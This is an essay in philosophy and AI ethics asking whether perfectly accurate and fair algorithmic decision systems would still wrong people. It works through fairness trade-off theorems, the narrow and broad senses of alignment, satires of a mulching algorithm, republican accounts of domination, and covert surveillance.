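# Are There Harms from AI Systems That Perfect Accuracy and Fairness Cannot Remove?

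## What perfect accuracy and fairness would mean

Banks, courts, police forces and welfare agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, who waits for trial in jail, and whose benefit claim gets a second look. Critics mostly complain that these systems misjudge people and that their mistakes or burdens fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Many researchers in computer science, law and philosophy are trying to fix both problems. If they succeeded completely, would anything about the systems still be objectionable?

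We can test a complaint about an AI system by supposing that the system makes no errors and meets its fairness standard. If the complaint would still apply, it points to a *remaining harm*, one that greater accuracy or fairness cannot remove. Other complaints may be very serious, but better engineering would resolve them.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) runs half of this test on COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. He asks whether using the score would have been just if journalists had found no racial disparity in it, but he doesn't assume away its errors. The full test removes the errors too. This deliberately favours the technology, because as long as errors remain, almost any objection can be answered with "fix the errors". Perfect prediction of human behaviour may well be impossible, but one can still ask what would be wrong with using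 it.

### Errors and fairness standards

Most of these systems look for some trait, either a present fact (this face belongs to a wanted man) or a future event (this borrower will default). A *false positive* is a person without the trait whom the system flags, and a *false negative* is a person with the trait whom it misses. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the standard definitions of the false positive rate, which is the share of people without the trait whom the system flags, and the false negative rate, which is the share of people with the trait whom it misses. Perfect accuracy means that both rates are zero when measured against the trait itself, so a system meant to predict crimes is not perfectly accurate just because it predicts arrests without error.

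Fairness is harder to define, because researchers have proposed many statistical definitions of it. *Calibration* requires a score to mean the same thing in every group, so that in each group, 60% of the people who score 60% have the trait. *Equal error rates* requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate to each be the same across groups. *Equal selection rates* requires the system to flag the same share of each group.

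Suppose a lender scores two groups of 1,000 borrowers each. In group A, 400 will default; in group B, 200 will. These shares, 40% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. The lender's score is calibrated for both groups and has only two values, a high band with a 60% risk of default and a low band with a 10% risk. Group A must therefore have 600 people in the high band (360 of whom default) and 400 in the low band (40 of whom default). Group B must have 200 in the high band (120 defaults) and 800 in the low band (80 defaults).

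Among borrowers who would have repaid, the lender flags 240 of 600 in group A (40%) and 80 of 800 in group B (10%). But it fails to flag only 10% of the defaulters in group A, compared with 40% in group B.

The lender could build a different predictor that wrongly flags 20% of reliable borrowers and misses 20% of defaulters in both groups. But then flagged people in the two groups would no longer have the same chance of defaulting. Of the 440 people it flags in group A, 320 (73%) default. Of the 320 it flags in group B, 160 (50%) default. A loan officer who knows this has a reason to treat flagged people from group A more harshly.

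| | Calibrated, imperfect | Equal error rates, imperfect | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged (A / B) | 600 / 200 | 440 / 320 | 400 / 200 |
| Flagged people who default (A / B) | 60% / 60% | 73% / 50% | 100% / 100% |
| False positive rate (A / B) | 40% / 10% | 20% / 20% | 0% / 0% |
| False negative rate (A / B) | 10% / 40% | 20% / 20% | 0% / 0% |

No cleverer score escapes the conflict, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The only exceptions are groups with equal base rates and perfect prediction. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short route to the result. If a score is calibrated, its average within a group equals the group's base rate, *p*. Suppose that future defaulters get the same average score, *d*, in both groups, and that people who will repay also get the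 same average score, *r*, in both. (This is the form that equal error rates takes for scores.) Then in each group

*p* = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

Write this out for A and for B, subtract one from the other, and the result is

*p*(A) − *p*(B) = (*p*(A) − *p*(B)) × (*d* − *r*).

If the base rates differ, *d* − *r* must equal 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so *d* is 1 and *r* is 0. The score is therefore perfect, with every defaulter getting 1 and everyone else getting 0.

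Even short of perfection, the conflict shrinks as accuracy improves. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) consider any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole. They show that the weighted sum of its miscalibration within groups and its imbalance in scores between groups always equals a "total unfairness budget". The budget is the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups divide between the two outcomes. For the lender's calibrated score, the mean squared error is 0.15. Group A supplies 67% of the defaulters and 43% of the repayers, a gap of 0.24, so the budget is about 0.036. Halving the squared error halves the budget, and at zero error the budget is zero. The sum is a net one, so violations in opposite directions can cancel. The theorem supports the view that making systems more accurate makes them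 fairer, at least by these two standards.

The perfect predictor does not produce equal selection rates. It flags 40% of group A and 20% of group B, because those are the people who will default. To flag 300 people in each group, the lender would have to approve 100 future defaulters in A and reject 100 reliable borrowers in B. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object to equal selection rates as a standard because it rules out a predictor that matches the actual outcome and so "can hardly be considered discriminatory".

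That is convincing about the predictor but less so about the lending. If people in group A default more often because employers have long shut them out of good jobs, lending based on a perfectly accurate score passes that injustice on. So a system can be "perfectly fair" in the sense of being calibrated with equal error rates and still leave a complaint about unequal selection unanswered. A longer list of standards would not help. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that wherever the data of two groups differ, a system that satisfies any finite checklist of criteria still violates some further one. Many of those further violations may not matter morally, but the result does mean that the idea of a system that is "fair in every statistical sense" is not generally coherent.

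### Harms and wrongs

All these standards compare groups with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates comparative complaints ("you treat me worse than you treat them") from non-comparative ones ("you treat me worse than you ought to"). Treating everybody equally badly would resolve a comparative complaint but not a non-comparative one, which statistics about groups will not detect. Technical work nonetheless focuses heavily on comparative complaints. Edenberg and Wood (2023) observe in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* that it often reduces worries about harm to measurements of bias in a system's results.

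A harm sets back someone's interests. A wrong violates a claim they have, such as a right, whether or not it leaves them worse off. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A baker who opens a better shop next door harms the old baker without wronging him. A neighbour who borrows your car without asking, and returns it clean with a full tank, wrongs you but may not harm you.

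The distinction between harms and wrongs matters here because a flawless system may well leave people no worse off in any way they would notice. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms they found into five broad types, from unfair allocation of resources to damage to society at large. They define harms as "adverse lived experiences". That definition is sensible for a practical checklist, but it implies that a person who never finds out what a system did, and never feels its effects, has no complaint. That may be true, but a definition should not settle it without argument. "Remaining harm" therefore has to cover wrongs as well as harms in the strict sense.

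### Two meanings of "aligned"

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend or value, but this goal is highly ambiguous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, start from a narrow technical sense, in which a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. They point out that such a system will pursue bad outcomes if it is given to people with thoughtless or malicious goals. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, call a similar idea "task reliability" and contrast it with "social judiciousness", under which a system is misaligned if it creates or worsens bad trends in society. A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers wished, can be reliable in this sense without being socially judicious.

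In this test, *narrow alignment* means that the system does its assigned task correctly and without bias. *Broad alignment* means that the system acts on everything that matters morally, including people's freedom and privacy. Some researchers aim for broad alignment. *Positive Alignment* (2026), by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, lists the loss of human autonomy among existing failures of alignment and calls for systems that support human flourishing on terms that users set for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) makes a related distinction between a minimalist aim, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of values and avoids unsafe outcomes, and a maximalist aim, which seeks the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world.

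If "aligned" has the broad meaning, an aligned system leaves nothing objectionable behind, because anything objectionable that remained would show that the system was not aligned. This is true by definition, so it tells us little. Großmann (2026) warns of a similar problem in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Once people treat harmful outcomes as evidence of misalignment, the word risks becoming a catch-all for failure. His example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000, on request and with no foreseeable danger. If Transformers later did grave damage to society, the original system would become misaligned under a standard based on consequences.

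The test is worth running only with the narrow meaning, because the way to work out what the broad meaning contains is to see what narrow alignment leaves out. The broad meaning is still a useful target even though it is complete by definition, just as health is a useful target for doctors. Whether a system's good behaviour could ever supply everything in that target, such as freedom, is a separate question.

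Jha and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Harms from incompetence arise because a system is bad at its task, and harms from "misdirected competence" arise because it is good at it. The plainest example of misdirected competence is a joke. Perfect accuracy would remove the harms from incompetence.

### The mulching proposal

In *A Mulching Proposal*, Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) write as earnest researchers helping a company, Logan-Nolan Industries, improve an algorithm. The company turns old people into a nutritious slurry, which it sells as substitutes for everyday foods. Because volunteers have run short, the company has built a system that searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, uses computer vision to pick out those who look older than 60, and sends drones to collect them.

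The researchers review the system against three widely used principles: fairness, accountability and transparency. For fairness, they compare how often it selects people of different races and genders. At first it tags 44.6% of white cisgender men for mulching and, depending on race, between 0.7% and 3.4% of transgender and non-binary people. After the engineers add data on 3,000 more people, the rates are all between 41.2% and 56.9%. The rate for white cisgender men does not change, so the company achieves parity by mulching more people from every other group.

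For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and a human operator hears the objection. Relatives then have 30 days to appeal, and if they win, the company offers them a replacement elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone recites the variables behind the decision, such as the number of birthday cards received, and a public website lets anyone try the model on their own photographs. The system now passes, but an imaginary critic in the paper points out that "they're making people into sausage", so the trouble may not lie in the method.

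Mulching is a counterexample to the claim that passing the three checks makes a system acceptable. It passes all three and is still unacceptable, and one such case is enough to refute the claim.

The checks in the story are weak. The audit covers race and gender but not age, the trait by which the company picks its victims. It also reports only how often the system selects each group, so it would not reveal unequal error rates. But the killing would be no better if the system were perfect and everyone it took really was old and friendless. It would still be murder if the company dropped the age rule and drew victims by lot from the whole population, so that no group fared worse than any other.

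The complaint about accountability is stronger. The paper defines accountable systems as "answerable to the people subject to them", and people with real power to challenge the company would close the plant. The company offers much less. A man in front of the drone may argue that he is 58, or that he has more friends than his data suggest, but not that the company should stop turning people into food. The satire therefore counts against appeals that can only correct a misclassification. It leaves open whether a fuller form of *contestability*, in which the people affected can challenge the programme itself and have it changed, would have caught the problem.

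*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), a sequel, extends the satire to alignment. In it, a start-up trains its mulching model on the values of each of the 32 communities it serves. In the three communities for which the paper prints figures, the share of each group that the model mulches is within four percentage points of the share the community prefers. The model matches what each community happens to want, and a community can want something monstrous. This can look like broad alignment because the target is people's values, but a system that acted on everything that matters morally would refuse to mulch anyone.

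Both satires rely on the killing for their force, which limits what they can prove. Everyone counts death as a harm, and an official with a card index could have drawn up the same list. Without the killing, a company would still read people's messages, count their friends, hold enormous power over them, and make decisions about their lives that they had no part in. Keyes and colleagues don't argue that any of this would be objectionable if nothing bad came of it. A sceptic can accept the whole satire, agree that purposes matter, and still maintain that there is nothing serious to object to in a flawless system with a decent purpose. Answering the sceptic requires a case in which the purpose is decent and nobody gets hurt.

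## The kind master: power that is never used

A slave might have a good-natured master who leaves him alone. The law allows the master to whip him, sell him or lock him up on a whim, but the master never does. The slave goes where he likes and says what he thinks. Most people feel that he still has something serious to complain about, though it is hard to say what. The sceptic ought to disagree, because the slave comes to no harm.

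The republican tradition in political philosophy (not the American party) holds that a slave with a kind master isn't free. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the tradition's vocabulary to Rome, where *dominatio* was the relationship in which a slave (*servus*) depended on the will of a master (*dominus*). A free person (*liber*) could make the ordinary choices of life under the law's protection, whatever anybody else wished. Cicero, in his eighth speech against Mark Antony (43 BC), said that even when a master gives no trouble, the wretched thing is that he can if he wants to.

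The main rival to this view is freedom as non-interference, which Isaiah Berlin called "negative" liberty. It holds that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out some awkward results. On this view, a kind master's slaves are freer than a cruel master's, and a slave becomes freer as he gets better at reading his master's moods and pleasing him. A lightly governed colony loses freedom if it wins independence and then elects a government that passes more laws. Joseph Priestley disagreed with this way of looking at the American colonies. He wrote in 1769 that they were in servitude, however light their taxes, because a power that could make them pay one penny could make them pay their last.

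Real slavery is a misleading example, though, because its wrongness is "heavily overdetermined", as the philosopher Jake Zuehl puts it in a remark Pettit quotes. The kind master still owns a human being and lives off his labour, and that may be why we sense that something is badly wrong. Republicans need a definition that isolates the master's power, and then cases that involve fewer other wrongs.

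### What domination is

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) quotes three conditions for domination that Philip Pettit gave in 1996. One person dominates another, even if he never interferes, to the extent that he has "the capacity to interfere", "with impunity and at will", in "certain choices that the other is in a position to make".

Pettit defines interference as removing one of a person's options, replacing it (typically by attaching a penalty to it), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. He gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government. At election time the employer lets her say what she likes, but she has only their permission, which they could withdraw.

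Republicans have traditionally used the word "arbitrary" for "at will". Pettit calls a power of interference arbitrary when nobody checks it, and he distinguishes this from a power of arbitrary interference, which sounds like a verdict on how someone uses the power. "Arbitrary" here doesn't mean "random", because a slave who can predict his master perfectly is as much in his power as one who can't. It doesn't mean "unjust" either. If it did, we would have to settle what justice requires before we could say who was free.

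Republicans disagree about what kind of check on power is enough. On the procedural view, power stops being arbitrary when effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it. On the democratic view, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. A well-run empire that published its laws and always followed them might satisfy the procedural view, but it would fail the democratic one.

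Pettit holds the democratic view and illustrates it with a drinks cupboard. Andrea gives Bob the key and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. When she begs and Bob refuses, he interferes with her choice but doesn't dominate her, because he is acting on her terms. Simpson (2017) points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Bob would dominate her if he held on to the key because she irritated him, or because he thought sobriety would be good for her. Whether he dominates her depends on whether she controls his behaviour, which might be exactly the same in each case.

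Republicans treat democratic law in the same way. The state interferes with people when it taxes them, forbids things and imprisons offenders, but it doesn't dominate them if they share equally in controlling it through elections, independent courts and the chance to contest its decisions. Pettit calls his standard the tough-luck test. If the government decides to build a prison behind someone's house, she should have good reason to think that this was just bad luck, and that a properly working system could have produced the same decision without any official wishing her ill.

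The analogy with Andrea is loose. She decides when Bob hands over the key, whereas a voter has one vote among millions, and Simpson doubts that equal shares this small give anybody control. People also want more from a government than freedom from domination. The encyclopedia gives the example of a community whose rules are non-arbitrary but regulate life down to the tiniest detail. Most of us would hate living there, even though nobody would be at the mercy of anyone's whim.

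No law makes interference impossible, so Pettit also has to say how much protection is enough. Under his *eyeball test*, people have enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. The test applies to what he calls the basic liberties, the choices that matter for a decent life in a given society, such as speaking, associating, moving house and changing jobs. It concerns people's reasons rather than their feelings, so a free man who drops his gaze out of timidity may still have enough protection, while a slave brave enough to stare his master down still has good reason to fear him.

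### Is it only a matter of odds?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two defenders of negative liberty, think the ordinary idea of freedom already explains everything that troubles us about the slave. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) stresses that their dispute with republicans here is about the meaning of freedom, not the republicans' political proposals.

Their first move is to count combinations of actions. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, argues that a person's overall liberty depends on which options she can exercise together or one after another. Suppose a slave can criticise his master in the morning and visit his sister in the afternoon. He can do either, neither or both, which makes four courses of action. If the master locks up his critics, the slave can still criticise or visit, but he can't do one and then the other, so only three courses remain.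 Even if the master has never locked anybody up, because the slaves have all kept quiet, Kramer can still say that they are less free than they would be without the master.

Second, Carter and Kramer argue that how free people are depends partly on how likely others would be to stop them if they tried to act. Kind masters can lose their tempers, go bankrupt, or die and leave the estate to an heir. So in practice, people under arbitrary power nearly always run a higher risk of interference than people who aren't, and Carter and Kramer believe this higher risk accounts for the fear and precariousness that republicans describe.

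Carter and Kramer concede, as Goldwater notes in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, that on their account the slave's unfreedom depends on likelihood and contingent fact. In my example, a slave whose master has a 2% chance of locking him up for a critical remark has an expected 3.98 courses of action out of four. A free man whose enemy has a 2% chance of locking him up for the same remark also has 3.98. If freedom depends only on these likelihoods, the two are equally free, at least in this part of their lives.

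The disagreement is easier to see in a case without slavery. Ana and Ben both drive to market, and each has a 2% chance of losing the route this year. Ana's risk is that a landslide will block her road. Ben's road crosses private land, and his risk is that the owner will choose to lock the gate, which she can do whenever she likes. Are Ana and Ben equally free?

Kramer can say no without accepting republicanism. On his definition, people are unfree to do something only if other people's actions or dispositions prevent them from doing it. If the obstacle is natural, they are merely unable. He can't run a mile in under three minutes, for example, but nobody has taken that freedom away from him. Ana therefore risks being unable to do something, while Ben risks being unfree to do it. Both theories distinguish accident from human will, so the example as it stands doesn't favour either.

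A third driver, Cara, lets us test whether power matters apart from the chance that it will be used. Nobody today has the right to close her road, but there is a 2% chance that a developer will buy the land, acquire the right and use it at once. Cara and Ben face the same risk of the same unfreedom, imposed by other people. If only the odds matter, they are equally badly off.

Pettit would say that Ben is worse off. It is possible *for* the owner to shut Ben's gate, given who she is and how things now stand. In Cara's case, it is only possible *that* somebody will gain such a power. Both drivers should worry about interference in proportion to how likely it is. Ben has a further reason for concern because he is already under someone's power. Even if the chance of the owner locking the gate fell to one in a million, he could still drive to market only because she allowed it.

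One sign that this further ground matters is that Ben has someone to please and Cara does not. He may find himself sending the owner a ham at Christmas and laughing at her jokes. Carter can reply that if the ham lowers the risk, then driving to market *without* sending one is a less secure option, and he has already counted that. If the ham makes no difference, Ben is wasting his money. I think this reply accounts for Ben's efforts to please the owner, but not for her control over the gate. Even after we subtract every effect on the odds, another person still decides in Ben's case and not in Cara's.

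Whether this counts as a loss of freedom is partly a question about words. Simpson says one side hears "she will not interfere, but she could" and the other hears "she could interfere, but she will not", and he fears the debate will stagnate there. The label matters less here than whether Ben has a complaint, and a single gate gives him a small one at most. Pettit would agree, since he thinks domination is clearly objectionable only when it reaches a person's basic liberties. A slave's master has power over far more than a gate, including where the slave lives, whom he marries and what he says.

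The likelihood that power will be used still matters a good deal to how bad things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* reports Ian Shapiro's example of a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but, as everybody knows, beats up only the black ones. It would be odd to tell the white children that they are in the same position as the black children. A republican can reasonably reply that the bully dominates all of them and that the black children have a second, much worse grievance. But this reply gives up any claim that domination is the only thing wrong with power.

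### Is everyone dominated?

If the mere capacity to interfere is enough for domination, far too much may count as domination. A strong man could knock down most of the people he passes in the street. A devoted nurse could throw her patient down the stairs. Republicans answer that such people can't do so *with impunity*, because the law would punish them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, Carter, who takes part in this dispute himself, asks how likely punishment has to be. Is it enough if 70% of street stabbings lead to prosecution? Even if all of them did, there would still be some stabbings.

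Simpson has a more radical version of the objection. He imagines a slave with three masters. No master can interfere alone, but any two can together. Suppose one master is eager to interfere and the other two are kind. Each kind master dominates the slave, because a change of heart by either would be enough to ruin him. Now suppose the eager master turns kind as well. Simpson argues that the slave is still unfree. He still has reason to please his masters, and he can rely only on their goodwill, which Pettit has always said isn't protection.

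The same problem applies to anyone with neighbours. Simpson describes a Dalit, a member of the group that other Hindus once called untouchable, drawing water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so no single villager can hurt him, but two or three together could. In living memory they might have killed him for using the well. Suppose that all the villagers have since come to reject caste, and that he now fetches his water without worrying. Only their beliefs have changed, and if a master's change of heart can't free his slave, it is hard to see how the villagers' change of heart could have freed this man.

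A republican might answer that domination requires a single will, belonging to a person or an organisation, that could decide the matter alone, and that no such will threatens the slave of the three kind masters. Simpson thinks republicans can't give this answer, because they rely on the people to keep the state in check. No single citizen can stop a rogue government. Citizens can do it only together, as holidaymakers on a beach can form a chain and rescue a swimmer whom none of them could reach alone. Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible whether or not such joint powers are real. If they are, the three kind masters have one, and so do any citizen's neighbours. If they aren't, nobody checks the state, and it dominates everyone.

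Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that a group has a power only if it is ready to act. Any two residents near a park could together overpower a woman who jogs there every evening. But even if two of them want to, they can't act as a team unless each knows that the other wants to and both know of a plan, such as a time and a place to meet. In a healthy society they are unlikely to find out, because raising the subject with a stranger is dangerous. Lovett and Pettit contrast this with a café in the American South early in the twentieth century. When a black customer walks in, every white customer knows that if one of them orders him out, the rest will back the order. That group already has the power and dominates him, even if no one says anything.

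The same requirement lets them defend popular control. In a good democracy, citizens know that if the government turned abusive, protesters could count on wide support, so the people are ready to resist. They have no comparable understanding about ganging up on a randomly chosen individual. Pettit's 2026 draft adds a traffic comparison borrowed from Frank Lovett. Drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but that doesn't make them able to attack cyclists jointly, since they have no plan for doing so.

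This answer works better for the jogger than for the masters. Three men who jointly own a slave could quickly agree on a plan. Lovett and Pettit allow that such a slave may well have reason to be afraid, but they attribute this to the *probability* that his masters will form a team, and deny that the masters dominate him until they have the means to act together. This is essentially Carter and Kramer's argument. Simpson replies, as Carter reports it, that large or well-placed groups will meet the new conditions anyway.

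Sean Ingham and Lovett propose another test, which is whether it would make any practical difference if everyone learned for certain that a particular person would never interfere. In a society that lets husbands rule their wives, news that one husband is harmless changes how people treat his wife. Employers, for example, might now offer her work, which shows that his power had been affecting her situation. In San Francisco the same news would change nothing, because people there already expect husbands not to interfere. Critics answer that the news changes nothing only when interference was already too unlikely to worry about, so the test still depends on probability. They also describe a husband who could stop his wife from leaving the house, when everyone knows that she is dying and deeply depressed and has no wish to go out. News of his good intentions would change nobody's behaviour,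 yet he still has her in his power.

Simpson concludes that freedom must depend in part on other people's decency, which he calls civic virtue, and that republicans were wrong to demand an external check on every power. I think he is right that nobody can be completely protected from everybody else, but he needs a stronger claim to answer the case of the kind master. Domination comes in degrees, and neighbours who would have to conspire, break the law and risk prison dominate a person far less than an owner who need only change his mind. Simpson denies that joint domination is mild, and says that readers in peaceful countries forget how easily a mob can form. Where mobs do form easily, the reasonable response is to call the people they threaten less free, not to think better of masters.

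### Rank instead of power

Niko Kolodny agrees that something is wrong even when the master is kind, but thinks republicans have misdescribed it. According to Pettit's draft, Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that the evil is subordination, ranking below another person as an inferior, and that every human being has a claim against it. He suggests that our dislike of subordination is a legacy of the pecking orders of other social animals, transformed by language and self-consciousness.

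Subordination differs from domination in several ways. Someone may be an inferior because another person has power over him, but also because he has less influence than others over third parties, or because people give him less regard than they give others for no good reason. These inequalities matter less when they are brief, confined to one part of life or easy to escape. Kolodny calls such inequalities "tempered". The most important difference here is that subordination requires more than unequal power. In Kolodny's example, Hyman has power over Loman but subordinates him only if Hyman exercises that power or welcomes having it, or if Loman submits, for instance by fearing it or feeling grateful that Hyman doesn't use it.

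Only natural persons can subordinate or be subordinated. Kolodny calls it "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person below a collective body. When we resent the state's power over us, our complaint is against the officials who make its decisions, because the state is other people "when the robes and badges are stripped away". Their power needn't make them our superiors if they use it only for impersonal reasons, answer to us for it, and give everyone an equal opportunity to influence what they do.

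This theory handles Simpson's problem well. Strangers in a park who might band together don't outrank the jogger, so she has no complaint against them. The theory also gives a natural account of the kind master. There is something horrible about his slaves having to be grateful to him for not whipping them.

Pettit replies that Kolodny has mistaken the republican worry for a fear of a merely possible world in which the master turns nasty. The master's power is a fact about this world, just as Ben's gate is. Pettit also says that a person may be dominated without knowing or minding it. Suppose that someone learns years later that another person could have interfered with his basic liberties all along. Pettit says he will see that he was badly placed at the time. Kolodny has to say that he wasn't anyone's inferior, since neither his own feelings nor anyone's conduct towards him had made him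 one.

I find the example less decisive than Pettit does. People are also shaken to learn that they drove for years with faulty brakes, but they are reacting to the danger they were in, since nobody was dominating them. To show that hidden power is itself objectionable, we have to add that the other person would certainly never have used it. The shock would then surely be milder, though I doubt it would disappear. This matters because the legal scholar Andrew Roberts builds on Pettit's theory to explain what is wrong with watching people who never find out.

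Pettit holds that a dominator, unlike his victim, must know about his power. Someone who doesn't know he has the means to interfere isn't really able to do so, just as a man can't spend money he doesn't know he has. If the master dies and his estate passes to a cousin overseas, and nobody else has authority in the meantime, the slaves are under no one's power until a letter reaches the cousin some weeks later. They don't notice when the master's power ends or when the cousin's begins. This is strange, but I don't think it is absurd, because the slaves face a future threat to their freedom before the letter arrives and need somebody's permission afterwards.

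Pettit and Kolodny differ most deeply over remedies. Pettit thinks protection under law, with some help from social norms, is the only reliable cure for domination, and that it works whether or not anyone's attitudes change. He compares it to antibodies in the blood, which make a person immune simply by being there. Subordination, by contrast, seems to be something the parties could end themselves. Pettit's example is Torvald and Nora, the husband and wife in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, where the law gives Torvald power over Nora. If subordination were the problem, Pettit says, it would be enough for Torvald to be entirely well-meaning, and perhaps to regret his position.

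This is unfair to Kolodny, as Pettit's own summary of the book shows. In that summary, Loman's submission can subordinate him whatever Hyman does, and gratitude counts as submission. A well-meaning Torvald would therefore still be the superior of a grateful Nora. Both would have to change their attitudes to escape this hierarchy, but they could escape it without any change in the law, so Pettit's point still holds. If Torvald were ashamed of his legal rights and never used them, and Nora paid them no attention, Kolodny would seem to have no complaint left on her behalf. Pettit would say that she still lives as she likes only because Torvald lets her.

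The two theories also differ when the powerful party isn't a human being. Kolodny has to trace the power of a company or a ministry to the people in charge of it. Pettit doesn't, because he thinks any agent with a will can dominate. Robert Sparrow has used Pettit's theory to object to a benevolent superintelligent machine.

### Less of a master

If the republican is right, the kind master can't answer his slaves' complaint by behaving better. He might learn never to punish an innocent slave. He might punish men and women, old and young, by the same standard. He might even give up punishment altogether. These changes would make the slaves' lives much better, but he could reverse them tomorrow, and nobody could stop him. The republican remedy is "to render him less of a master", in the encyclopedia's phrase, rather than to improve his character. We can do that by curbing his power or by making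 the slaves less dependent on him, for example with courts that will hear them or a right to leave.

Other goods sometimes outweigh the objection to unchecked power. Parents have a great deal of this power over small children, and we don't abolish it, because that would also abolish family life. Yet laws that protect children from their parents have been a clear gain, even for children whose parents would never have hurt them. Even if we have to accept such power, a promise from the person who holds it to be careful, accurate and fair doesn't answer the objection.

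## The unseen observer: watching without misuse

A slave knows he has a master, but someone can watch a person for years without her knowing. Suppose a couple go into the bushes, expecting to be alone, and a birdwatcher watches them through his binoculars. He takes no photographs and tells nobody, and the couple never find out. Their lives go exactly as they would have without him. If he has wronged them, it isn't by making a mistake or treating them worse than he treats other couples.

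In *Privacy, Freedom, and Respect for Persons* (1971), the philosopher Stanley Benn held that covert watching wrongs people even if they never learn of it. He discusses a couple in the bushes who decided what to do believing that nobody could see them. The watcher knows this belief is false, because his watching makes it false, and he lets them act on it for his own reasons. Benn objects that the watcher fails to respect them as people making choices. A birdwatcher who stumbles on the couple and looks away does not disrespect them in this way.

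The watcher takes away the privacy the couple went into the bushes to get, which is more than letting them believe something false. People often do the latter out of kindness. A host may hide from a guest that he can't stand her singing, but this only leaves her mistaken about his opinion.

Arthur Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) has a companion case. While you are out, a stranger picks your lock without damaging it and takes a nap in your bed. He brings his own sheets, wears a hairnet and leaves no trace. Ripstein uses the case against John Stuart Mill's principle that society may forbid only conduct that harms others. The nap harms nobody, yet almost everyone thinks the law may forbid it. Ripstein thinks this is because the stranger has used your home for a purpose you didn't choose. A follower of Mill can reply that nobody would feel secure at home if the law allowed such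 naps, so the harm would come from allowing them in general. That may be a good reason for the law, but it is an odd explanation of what this particular man did to you.

The nap, like the borrowed car, is a wrong without a harm, but that doesn't show that watching is too. Facts about you don't belong to you in the way your bed does. A neighbour who sees you stagger home drunk learns something about you but takes nothing from you. The case against the birdwatcher therefore has to rest on Benn's argument about choice.

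The birdwatcher also has no worthwhile purpose. Allen (2008), in *The virtuous spy*, defines spying as secretly monitoring or investigating what other people believe, intend or do, and asks what reason there is to refrain if you can put the facts to good use. A state looking for terrorists could give the couple a better justification for watching them than the birdwatcher could.

### Records that nobody read

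In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records included both phone numbers and the time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA's British counterpart, GCHQ, was tapping fibre-optic cables under a programme called Tempora. GCHQ stored everything that passed through the cables for several days and kept selected parts for longer. Analysts searched these stores for leads, but no human ever looked at most of the material.

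If such a programme were perfectly accurate, a computer would scan everyone's messages and pass an analyst only those of people who were planning an attack. It would treat all groups alike, and no human would read an innocent person's messages. What would innocent people have lost?

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005) that collecting and processing data by machine cannot in itself invade privacy, since "a computer is not a sentient being". He thought the initial sifting protects privacy, because it keeps most private data away from intelligence officers. For him, the only valid ground for forbidding officers to read what remains was the fear that they would use it to blackmail or intimidate the administration's political enemies. He considered this danger remote because American government leaks so much. On Posner's view, a more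 accurate filter makes everyone's privacy safer.

The philosopher Kevin Macnish argues more carefully for part of this conclusion. In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018), he imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and coming back half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. He panics. The stranger explains that she picked it up to keep it safe and hasn't opened it. For half an hour he had no control over the diary, but nobody read it, and Macnish thinks he lost no privacy. By the same reasoning, a government that collects messages without opening them doesn't violate anyone's privacy.

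Macnish argues against philosophers who define privacy as control over information about oneself. Julie Inness, the most thorough of them, describes a woman who drags her friend into a closet because someone is trying to overhear them. Inness says the woman would shout "You are invading my privacy", not "You are threatening my privacy". Macnish answers that people use the shorter, stronger phrase in such moments, and that a threat to privacy can be wrong without being a loss of it. A defender of control can still agree with him about the diary. She can say that the control that matters is being the source of whatever information flows, and that no information has flowed while the diary stays shut.

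Macnish thinks bulk collection may be worse than an ordinary violation of privacy. People who know that an agency holds their messages feel vulnerable, and since they can't tell whether anyone has looked, they have reason to act as if someone had. They also run a higher risk that someone will look. These are serious points about real agencies, but they do little to explain what would be wrong with a secret programme that works perfectly. People feel vulnerable only if they know about the collection, and the risk shrinks as the agency becomes more trustworthy.

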